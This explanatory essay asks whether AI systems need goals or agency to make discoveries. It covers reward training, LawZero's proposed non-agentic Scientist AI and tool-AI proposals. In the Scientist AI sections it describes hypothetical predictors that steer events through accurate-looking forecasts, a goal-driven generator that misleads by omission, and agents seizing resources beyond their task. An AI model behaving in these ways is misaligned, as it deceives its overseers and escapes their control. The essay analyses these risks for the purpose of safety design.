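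The idea that an answer is "already in" the base model is also unclear, because a language model gives every string of text some probability, however small. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If reward training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model will succeed in more than one attempt in three. The training might teach no new kind of step, yet someone who can make only a hundred attempts could then expect to get the proof.

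Other studies found that reward training produced abilities the starting model seemed to lack. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model with rewards for longer than usual and on more varied tasks. It succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned from the answers of a reward-trained model, so it was not purely a predictor of ordinary text. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims improvements beyond the base model.

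Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test using invented functions on strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double each letter, so applying both in turn changes "cat" to "tac" and then to "ttaacc". The model first learned what each function did. After reward training on pairs of functions, it could handle longer combinations it had never practised. Training it to predict worked answers to the same problems did not have this effect. This is good evidence that reward training can teach a model to combine skills in a new way, although the researchers had chosen the skills and knew the answers.

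### Getting more from a base model without rewards

Another way to find out what a model has learned from prediction is to choose its answers more carefully. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this without training the model further or checking whether its answers were right. They took the probability that the base model gives each complete answer, raised it to a power such as 4, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This favours answers that were already likely under the model.

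Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from sharpening each word choice separately. Suppose a model begins its answer with method A 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. It begins with method B the other 60% of the time, then splits equally between six continuations, so each complete B answer has a probability of 10%. Raising only the first-choice probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them makes B more common, at about 84%. Doing the same to complete answers gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the six B answers a combined weight of 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006, so the model uses A about 98% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that the method favors steps that lead to a few likely continuations over steps that lead to many less likely ones.

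There are too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes an answer, then repeatedly rewrites it from some point onwards, and each new version is kept or rejected under a fixed rule based on how probable it is. They reported results as good as, and sometimes better than, those of a leading reward-training method. A faster version, *Power-SMC* (2026), matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons.

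Later results are less impressive. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried Karan and Du's method on AIME problems using a base model with 4 billion parameters. On the 30 problems from 2025, the method solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most probable next token did almost as well, at 13.3%. On 90 earlier problems, the method solved 10%, the same as ordinary sampling. It also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%. A base model's confidence may therefore be a good guide on problems that are fairly easy for it but a poor one on problems it usually gets wrong.

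Reward training may change an answer at only a few points. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes RL's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, similarly found that Karan and Du's method changes an answer mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. If so, the base model has most of the skills it needs but is often bad at choosing between them.

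The evidence suggests that much of what reward training appears to add was already in the model before that training, but that reward training can also combine abilities in new ways. Neither finding shows that these abilities need goals about the world, since a reward for a correct answer depends only on the answer.

### From predictions to new laws

There is evidence that training on prediction can produce general methods that nobody put into the system and that are occasionally new to humanity. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that some networks learn modular addition by a "pizza" algorithm, which was unfamiliar to people but understandable. It uses the midpoint between two numbers placed on a circle instead of adding their angles. The method was new, but people had solved the problem long before. None of the experiments with orbits, old text or reward training produced a deep concept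 that humanity lacked.

That is weak evidence that deep concepts need an agent. Most of the models were small, and most of the tests compared them with answers people already had, so those tests could not have detected an unfamiliar concept. The orbit experiments suggest a more specific obstacle, which is that a network trained only on orbits can predict them using ellipses, and would not predict them any better with a law that also applies to falling apples.

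Newton had a reason to connect orbits with falling objects. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/3,600 of the apple's, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's orbit gives the same figure. As in the example of the flooding cellars, more varied data would favour a common rule, because knowing that orbits are ellipses does little to help predict how apples fall.

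*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes training models on measurements from many areas of physics for this reason, in the hope that the variety will push them towards shared principles. This has not happened on a large scale yet. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), language models show that networks can learn structure that transfers between tasks, but such transfer is still rare in physical science. Variety may not be enough, since a large network could learn one set of rules for apples and another for moons. Researchers could check by training it on apples and planets, then giving it a few measurements of something new, such as a comet. A network that had learned a single law of gravity should need far fewer measurements than one learning about comets from scratch.

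## Predictors designed to have no goals

People write to persuade, to entertain or to get something done, so a predictor trained on their writing learns how they pursue their goals as well as what they know. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called the Scientist AI that would learn the facts without taking on the goals. It would explain data and estimate probabilities, and people could use it to speed up research, to check actions that AI agents propose, and to help build more intelligent systems safely. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author and a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

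If the design works, it will be a direct answer to Benson-Tilsen's question about non-agentic ways to reach new understanding. Its designers want a predictor that is as intelligent as possible, with few affordances and no goals about the world.

### One question through the system

Suppose a drug company's press release says of its new treatment for a lung disease, "The drug works". Before training, LawZero would rewrite this as "The company stated on 3 March that the drug works", which is true even if the drug is useless. Fornasiere and colleagues call this rewriting *contextualization*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements to appear in the data as plain facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said at a particular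 time.

The *estimator* is a neural network that gives the probability of one statement given others. Its training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that results from starting with a prior and updating it correctly on all the data. Whenever somebody claims that the drug works, the system has to consider "the drug works" as one possible explanation of the claim. Suppose 20% of such drugs work, and the company would put out its press release 95% of the time if the drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. After the press release, the probability that the drug works is

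0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23.

If a thousand websites copy the press release without checking it, the probability stays at 23%, whereas an ordinary text predictor would learn that "works" very often follows "the drug". If trial measurements are 12 times as likely when the drug works as when it doesn't, they raise the probability to about 78%.

The *generator* proposes hypotheses, and the estimator assigns them probabilities. One hypothesis might be that the doctors in the trial gave the drug to healthier patients. Suppose the estimator gives this a 30% chance of being right, and gives the drug a 40% chance of working if it is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong. The combined answer is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 75%. The doctor can see both the hypothesis and the combined answer.

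A separate program uses the estimator to predict how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a harm that people have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Limiting the increase from each answer does not limit the total increase, since 100 answers that each raised the odds by 1% could together multiply them by 2.7. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need a separate check on the total.

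Contextualization is the least developed part. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Even with perfect rewriting, the estimator might come to treat "the drug works" as meaning "most people say the drug works". Ravfogel and colleagues note that the "truth" researchers find inside ordinary language models is a simple notion of this kind, agreement with the majority of the training examples. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimator to do better because a single fact can explain many claims, measurements and translations at once, but they call this an assumption that needs testing. Krestnikov's results give reason to doubt it, since the small models tested mostly did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood. If everything on record about the drug came from its manufacturer, the data would do little to distinguish the two meanings.

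The estimator would still know how people behave, because it has to explain what they say. A user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug and get a plan that serves the user's goals. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only factual questions that are not about how agents behave.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the doctor now asks whether hospitals will run short of the drug next month. If the system publishes a forecast below 50%, hospitals order as usual and the chance of a shortage is 30%. If it publishes a higher forecast, they hoard the drug and the chance is 95%. Either 30% or 95% would therefore be accurate if the system published it.

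But the higher forecast gets a better score. If training measures the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a shortage and 0 for none), the expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the lower forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the higher one. Training on what happened after publication would therefore favour the forecast that causes a shortage, because hoarding makes the outcome easier to predict.

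A predictor can also steer events without giving a wrong probability. In an example based on one from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves one step left or right each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. A predictor that publishes 75% whenever the marker is to the left of position 10, and 25% whenever it is to the right, will bring it from 0 to 10 in about 20 turns on average. Every forecast is correct, so nobody could detect the steering by checking them against the results.

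LawZero's main protection is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never depends on the effects of the system's predictions. The estimator learns from a fixed set of records, and its designers may not choose between versions based on what happened after release. Later events can enter the records for a future system, but only as more facts to explain. This rule would be hard to follow strictly. If a laboratory abandons a design because its forecasts led to bad results, it is selecting by consequences, even if no training program does so.

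Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the rule. If two futures are interchangeable given the past, training must not favour predictors that bring about one over predictors that bring about the other. In the marker example, left and right are interchangeable, so training cannot favour steering towards 10 over steering towards −10. But a predictor that always steered towards 0 would satisfy the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. The rule also doesn't stop training from favouring predictors that bring about a shortage over those that bring about a normal month, because the two are not interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues say the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they have not analysed.

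The system still has to answer the doctor, and a good answer has to allow for its own effects. The proposed solution is to ask the estimator counterfactual questions: "If the system published 30%, what would be the chance of a shortage?" and "If it published 95%, what would be the chance?" The estimator can answer both without any reward for making either forecast come true. A forecast q is consistent if

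q = P(shortage, if the system publishes q).

A separate program then chooses between the consistent forecasts by a rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues also allow the program to choose the one with less predicted harm. That rule expresses a preference about the world, but people can see it. Both rules select 30% here. Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose a high forecast led the manufacturer to make more of the drug, cutting the chance of a shortage to 10%, while a low forecast left it at 80%. Any published number would then be wrong, and the program could either publish the number that came closest or give no answer.

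Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. Once the system has published 30%, nobody can see what would have happened if it had published 95%. Old forecasts are a poor guide, because forecasters mostly predicted shortages when shortages were already likely. The same problem made the invented drug look effective, because skilled doctors had chosen who received it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training on small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. That could teach the estimator that forecasts have effects, but not how hospital managers react to them. Publishing forecasts at random would show this, but would be an experiment on hospitals.

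### Are dangerous predictors too rare to find?

Severing the feedback removes one reason for training to produce goals, but training might still produce them by accident. LawZero's reply is that dangerous predictors are extremely rare. A network with random settings is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, and the ideal predictor at the end of training has none. The worry is about what training might produce in between. Bengio and colleagues prove that

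P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their distance from the ideal, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share.

To illustrate how small R might be, they imagine using the estimator to approve a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

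Training may find such a predictor even when the share is small. The network that learned to add modulo 113 is an example. If someone filled in the answers to all 12,769 sums at random, the chance of getting every one right would be about 10^−26,216. Training still reached nearly 100% accuracy because every right answer reduced the error. Bengio and colleagues accept this point, which is why their formula includes C. If R were 10^−20,000 and training multiplied it by 10^19,999, one trained predictor in ten would be dangerous.

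The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that training has no reason to favour dangerous predictors. This is plausible, and it is a real difference from training that rewards a system for its effects on the world. But there are several reasons not to rely on the very small numbers:

- A single flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million overlooked harm that builds up gradually, R would be at least about one in a million, however many errors the harm required. Errors in neural networks often do go together, as when training on insecure code made GPT-4o give hostile answers about other subjects. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume independence and that the figures are only an illustration.
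- The share that matters is the share among predictors that are equally close to the ideal. If very accurate predictors usually contain a general problem-solver, more of them may be dangerous than one would expect from looking at random networks.
- Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. If researchers trained 1,000 predictors independently and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%, and only for dangers that their tests could detect. Bengio and colleagues agree that tests can refute the claim but cannot establish it.
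- The theorem measures danger by the ideal predictor's own estimates. If the data or the prior led even the ideal predictor to overlook a hazard, a trained predictor that agreed with it would count as safe. Christiano's argument about civilisations inside a universal predictor concerns an error of this kind.

The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate answers. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one of several safeguards, along with independent verification and controls on how people operate the whole system.

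### What it could discover without experiments

Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Scientist AI does not perform experiments and has no goal of understanding more than it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit all the observations equally well, it averages over them and does not try to find out which is right.

The records of the two lights fit equally well whether X controls Y, Y controls X or a hidden switch controls both. A system that gives each arrangement a probability of one third will predict a 60% chance that Y is on if someone turns X on. That is the best forecast anyone could make from the records, but the true chance is 80% if X controls Y and 50% if not.

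Theories that fit the data equally well need not get equal weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours shorter descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does, so a theory that is ten bits shorter than its only rival could get a probability of about 99.9%. The system would then be nearly certain without any experiment. A hidden switch probably takes longer to describe than a direct link between the lights, so the system would lean against a hidden switch even in a house that had one.

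People can use the estimator to plan experiments even though it has no curiosity. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that predictions can be turned into experimental designs without agents trained by reinforcement learning. For the lights, a program could get each arrangement's predictions from the estimator and then calculate how informative each test would be. Working out which of three equally likely arrangements is right takes about 1.58 bits of information. Turning X on and looking at Y gives about 0.06 bits on average, whereas looking again without touching anything gives none. The program would recommend turning on one of the lights, and a person or a robot could do it. The result could be included as context in the next query, without retraining the estimator.

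The system cannot by itself make a discovery that depends on a measurement nobody has taken. In 1930 it might have given a fair probability to the undetected particle Pauli proposed, but physicists did not detect that particle, the neutrino, until 1956, with equipment they had built beside a nuclear reactor. Discoveries that need many rounds of testing would be slow if a person had to approve each round.

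How much this matters depends on the subject. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search a computer can check candidates at almost no cost, while tests in biomedicine are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A Scientist AI could prove theorems or identify two published findings that explain a third, but in biology it could often give only a probability that a hypothesis is true.

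A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden takes the further step. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how it searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology and, with the help of laboratory measurements, produced 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers selected hypotheses about five amino acids, and robots did much of the testing. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. A Scientist AI with the same records might have suggested this, but it could not have confirmed it. The testing required equipment and a plan, but not a preference about whether the yeast survived.

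New concepts are a separate difficulty. The estimator deals only with statements in words, mathematics or code, but existing words can describe a new concept. Before anyone had the word "gene", someone could have proposed that each pea plant carries two copies of something that affects flower colour, and passes one copy to each of its offspring. The estimator could have compared this idea with breeding records. Something has to propose the idea first, though, and in the Scientist AI the generator does this.

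### Does the generator bring agency back?

Fornasiere and colleagues give the generator more freedom than the estimator. They say it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator judges them neutrally. Similarly, a reader can accept a proof from someone untrustworthy after checking every line.

The generator need not have goals about the world. Bengio and colleagues say that any learned part that chooses which tools to use should count as successful only if it improves the estimator's predictions. A generator could follow the same rule and keep the hypotheses that best explain the fixed data. Such a search against a criterion is one possible answer to Byrnes's question about how a system could choose which ideas to keep without wanting anything to happen in the world. It might not lead to deep ideas, though. A generator given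 only planetary orbits to explain could stop at ellipses, as the orbit models did.

If the generator did have goals, the estimator might not be enough to contain them. In the case of the doctor's question, the estimator's answer fell from 78% to 75% after the generator raised the possibility that healthier patients had received the drug. A perfectly consistent estimator would have answered 75% both times, but a real one will sometimes be inconsistent, and the generator is useful partly because it corrects for this. A generator that had the goal of getting people to use the drug could fail to mention the healthier patients without saying anything false, and checking each of its statements would not reveal the omission. Using several separately trained generators would reduce this risk, as long as they did not all leave out the same things.

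Bengio and colleagues allow that the complete system may need some agency, for example for creative thought. They want to put any such agency in code that people can inspect and that the estimator supervises. That code may even call on an untrusted agentic model. The estimator would still be non-agentic, but this concedes a good deal to Benson-Tilsen. If such a system produced an important new idea, an agent might have come up with it, and the estimator might only have identified it as good. A better test of the non-agentic route would use a generator trained only to explain fixed data.

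### Still a design

No Scientist AI appears to have made a discovery yet. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, and the July paper by Bengio and colleagues reported no experiments with the system. LawZero's research page lists one experimental study, which found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal states. That study used ordinary language models, so it doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

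Other companies' systems have progressed much faster. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in one day in autumn 2026. This suggests that the usual methods, which include rewards, are currently the easier route to new results. But nobody has built a Scientist AI to compare, so this isn't evidence that one would fail. It also doesn't show that goals about the world caused the faster progress.

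Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system without agency could not compete with systems that search for information, run experiments and adapt. They reply that code around the estimator can do these things, but they leave the design of such a system for later work. As a cheaper first test, they propose further training an existing language model with their method on contextualized data. This could show whether the method makes a model more accurate or safer. It would provide less evidence about discovery by a system that never learned to imitate people, because the language model would already have learned to do so.

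## People supply the questions and machines supply the structure

A person can provide the goals and questions while a machine does the searching. Discovery then still involves a human agent. The Scientist AI would work partly this way, since people would decide what to ask it. Several other proposals divide the work differently.

### What each proposal leaves to people

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a group concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. One objection was that the group assumed such an AI would be an agent. Karnofsky suggested a *tool AI* instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it, and the program has no goal that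 would lead it to trick her into taking it.

According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If a tool would do better with more data, it can show which data would help and why, and a person can decide whether to collect it. Once the tool's proposals had proved reliable, he would let it collect some data without approval.

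This works well when somebody can list the options. A program can easily list the routes between two towns and score each one. In science, listing the options is often the hard part. A tool that scored every theory of disease known in 1800 would have scored them all low, and someone or something would still have had to propose a better one.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes replacing the single general agent with many AI services, each with a task limited in scope and time. Some would propose designs, others would criticise them, and others would build new services. Drexler discusses the worry that a powerful agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. The task could instead be divided among separate services that model cells, plan experiments and compare research proposals, while people oversee spending and any tests on patients.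 He expects people to gradually do less of the technical work and spend more time describing tasks and judging results.

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher Janus, proposes involving people much more closely in the search, using base models to extend their own thinking. The person writes the start of a text and the model offers several continuations. She picks one, edits it if she likes, and asks for more, or goes back and tries another branch. If she chooses between eight continuations 40 times, she has selected one of 8⁴⁰ possible paths, or about 10³⁶. The model produces variations that are far from blind, and the person selects among them. But she can only select ideas whose promise she can see, and she has to read every continuation.

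| | Tool AI | Bounded services | Person with a base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question | People | People, who may choose from suggestions | The person |
| Chooses the data | People, on the tool's advice | Services, within limits | Nobody, after training |
| Produces candidates | The tool | Services | The model |
| Judges them | The tool scores them and people decide | Other services, then people | The person |
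| Acts on the result | People | Services for routine tasks, people for major decisions | The person |

### Do tools lose to agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tool AIs will lose to agents for two reasons. Users want things done, so they will pay more for a system that does them. Agents will also be more intelligent, because the skills for choosing actions help a system learn and think.

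The argument about intelligence matters more for discovery. A system can choose which part of an input to examine closely, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from, how to design its own network and which experiments to run. Gwern gives evidence that choices at each of these levels improve results. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. A robot that tries its best guess, learns from the attempt and tries again can learn to grip objects. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, first learned to predict moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that people had never reached.

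Records of experts also leave out situations the experts were careful to avoid. A program that learns to drive from good drivers may get no examples of a car skidding towards a wall, so it won't learn how to respond to a skid like that.

Gwern offers a short proof too. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, and then it does as well as a tool. Whenever some other action would help, it can do better. So the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile, and that data may be expensive to get. The proof also compares only what the systems are able to do. An agent with its own goals might be able to give the best answer but have a reason not to. If its users can't check the answer, they may be better off with a slightly less capable tool.

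Most of the choices on Gwern's list also don't involve goals about the world. Giving more weight to one word in a sentence than another is a choice about how a language model uses its computation, and it doesn't require a preference about anything outside the computer. Neither does choosing training examples. Only experiments affect the world, and a fixed procedure can often run them. Gwern makes a good case that choosing data and searching against a criterion make discovery easier, but the evidence doesn't show that also having goals about the world helps.

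Drexler also notes that the system that learns from action doesn't have to be the system that acts. Self-driving cars send records of their journeys to a central laboratory, which trains a new version of the software, tests it and sends it back to the cars. A thousand cars collect as much experience in a day as one car would in nearly three years. The training program never drives, and no car changes as a result of its own journeys. The whole arrangement could be called an agent because the company running it has goals, but those goals belong to people.

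Drexler also argues that a limited task gives a system little reason to seek power. A program that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by acquiring more computers for next year. Whether research tasks are limited depends on how people state them. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery could serve even the aim of playing the best possible game of chess. "Prove this conjecture" also sets no limit on resources. "Spend up to 1,000 hours of computing time on this conjecture, then report" is much safer, though the limit helps only if the system follows it.

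Gwern's economic argument has held up better than Drexler's picture of the market. A single language model can now translate, write programs and discuss medicine, whereas Drexler expected broad abilities to come from combining specialised systems. Companies have also made such models into agents that carry out long tasks. But Drexler's argument about who makes the major decisions is still good. If a system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for people to choose between. Choosing what to research is a slow decision, so waiting a day for a person does much less harm there than in share trading.

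### Learning what a machine has learned

People possess a machine's discovery only if they can use it for new purposes themselves. Chess players learned from AlphaZero by watching its games. But its moves don't show which ideas produced them, and some of its ideas may be hard to notice in a game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero's network. Their method had four stages:

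1. They searched for vectors that stand for concepts. AlphaZero turns every position into a list of numbers. The researchers paired lines of play that it preferred with lines that it considered and rejected, and looked for a vector that gave the preferred lines higher scores.
2. They tested whether another machine could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the relevant moves, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose those moves in other positions.
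3. They tested whether the concept was new to people. They tried to rebuild its vector from the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games and from its activity in human games. If AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, the concept counted as new.
4. They taught the remaining concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players first tried to solve positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

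In a simplified example of the first stage, the network represents a preferred line as (3, 1, 0) and a rejected one as (1, 1, 2). Applying the vector (1, 0, −1) means subtracting the third number from the first, which gives 3 for the preferred line and −1 for the rejected one. A real position involves thousands of numbers, and very many vectors could separate a few pairs of lines. The published version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for meaningful new concepts to finding a needle in a haystack. The researchers used convex optimisation, a kind of search that cannot get stuck on a second-best answer.

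All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than they had at the start. This is encouraging, because players at that level already know a lot about chess. But there were only four of them, and no comparison group solved the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement could have come from getting used to unusual positions, or from learning to expect the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

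The method also favours concepts that are easy to pass on. The researchers dropped any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, so the study provides little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The test of novelty was also based only on games, so a concept that strong players understood but rarely had a chance to use might have counted as new.

The players learned from examples, without a definition of any concept. They may still possess the concepts, though they would possess them more fully if they could explain them to a student or use them in another game.

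Some of what a chess network learns may be further from human ideas. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They tested whether familiar concepts, such as control of the centre and a knight on a well-protected square, could be detected in its internal states. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers are closer to the choice of move, so the network may rely on concepts people have no words for. It may also have discarded information it had already used. Either way, people who look only for concepts they already have will miss a good deal.

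Chess is a convenient subject because AlphaZero can show the right move, whereas in science an idea taken from a model is only a hypothesis. Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, analyses fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. People wanted to know how it recognised samples from patients with Alzheimer's disease. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, and described this as a new class of biomarker for the disease.

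People can state this finding in a sentence, unlike a vector, and any laboratory can measure fragment lengths without the model, so the finding is easy to adopt and test. But the classifier's accuracy may reflect differences in the samples rather than the disease, since the way a clinic stores and processes blood can also affect the fragments. Confirming the finding would require samples from new patients at other clinics, and would still not explain why the lengths differ. The model supplied a clue, but people chose the disease, asked what the model was using and recognised that the answer might matter.

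### Who did what in the discoveries of 2026

Announcements of AI discoveries often leave it unclear how much the AI did. It helps to ask who chose the question, who searched for the answer, who checked it and how the system had learned.

Mathematics has produced the most results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). One result concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, cannot be zero. Another proves the Hodge conjecture, a famous question in geometry, for one family of shapes. Mathematicians had posed both questions long before. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

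Lean removes most doubts about the reasoning, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, a program might have to prove that every number of a certain kind has some property. If a mistake in the definition means that no number qualifies, the proof is easy but worthless.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. Finding them was useful, but the structure they contained was new only to people who didn't know of them.

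Even expert questions with known answers need checking. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard maths problems, to address errors in 42% of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the 43 hardest, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The people who set the problems already knew the answers, so these results show a great ability to search for structure that is new to the system, but they don't count as discovery for humanity.

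The dispute over an enzyme system shows how hard it can be to assign credit outside mathematics. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had chosen the system, done experiments on it and supplied some of what Claude appeared to find. Claude could still have contributed an important step, but judging how important would require knowing what information it received and when.

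Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) set up a fairer test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors reviewed and rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

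The study had only two questions, and researchers who have spent months on their own approach may judge another harshly. Still, it is more informative than its size suggests, because the researchers reported what happened whether or not it was impressive, while companies choose which successes to announce. The agents did well where there were clear tests, such as getting code to run, and failed where they had to decide what would count as a convincing answer.

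| | Who chose the question | Who searched | Who checked | How the system learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mathematicians, at least for the famous problems | An unreleased model | Lean, for many of them | Not public in detail |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians | GPT-6 Astra | People who knew the answers | Text prediction and rewards |
| Enzyme system | Probably biologists | Biologists and Claude | Disputed | Text prediction and rewards |
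| Open-ended AI research | The authors of the papers | Agents running Claude or GPT | The same authors | Text prediction and rewards |

No system in these cases clearly posed an important question that people had not already asked. A program may have helped choose which mathematical problems to attempt, but choosing from problems that mathematicians already care about is much easier than thinking of one they will come to care about.

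The cases give some support to the claim that agency is the easiest route, if "agency" means working through many steps and learning from rewards, because the systems that do this are far ahead. The cases give much less support to the claim that goals about the world help. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof without regard to anything outside mathematics, and people supplied the reasons for wanting the proof. Training might still have given the systems goals about the world, but there is no evidence in the record that such goals produced the results.

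Nobody has made the comparison that would show how much harder the alternatives to reward training are. One way would be to give a base model the same problems and computing time as a reward-trained model, along with a proof checker and a fixed program that decides which attempts to continue. If the base model solved nearly as many problems, reward training would seem convenient rather than necessary. If it solved almost none, that would be evidence that reward training is needed, but not that goals about the world are.

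### When people become the slow step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 choosing the question, 80 searching for the answer and 10 judging it. If a machine does the search 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 days. If the search takes no time, the project still takes 20. A better machine therefore can't make the project more than five times faster unless the people speed up as well.

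Gwern uses the same reasoning to explain why people get left out. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a share-trading system, removing her could double its speed, and a firm that keeps her may lose to one that doesn't. Keeping a person involved can also reduce quality, as happened in chess. In contests between teams of a person and a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just clicking on the wrong square.

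Research differs from chess because people decide what the results are for. The rules of chess define checkmate as a win, but no program can look up which disease a country should study first. Drexler treats human oversight of design as part of the task because the purpose is to give people what they want. People can also share the work, so a thousand mathematicians can read a thousand proofs at once. One well-chosen question can keep many machines busy for months.

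Reading is already a serious problem, though. If an expert needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take one person about 28 years with no time off. Proof checkers can reduce the time it takes to be confident that a result is correct, but not the time it takes to understand it. People can use many results without understanding them, as engineers do when they call a standard program to multiply matrices. This possession by proxy works as long as the result does what they expect. To extend the idea to a new case, they have to understand it or go back to the machine.

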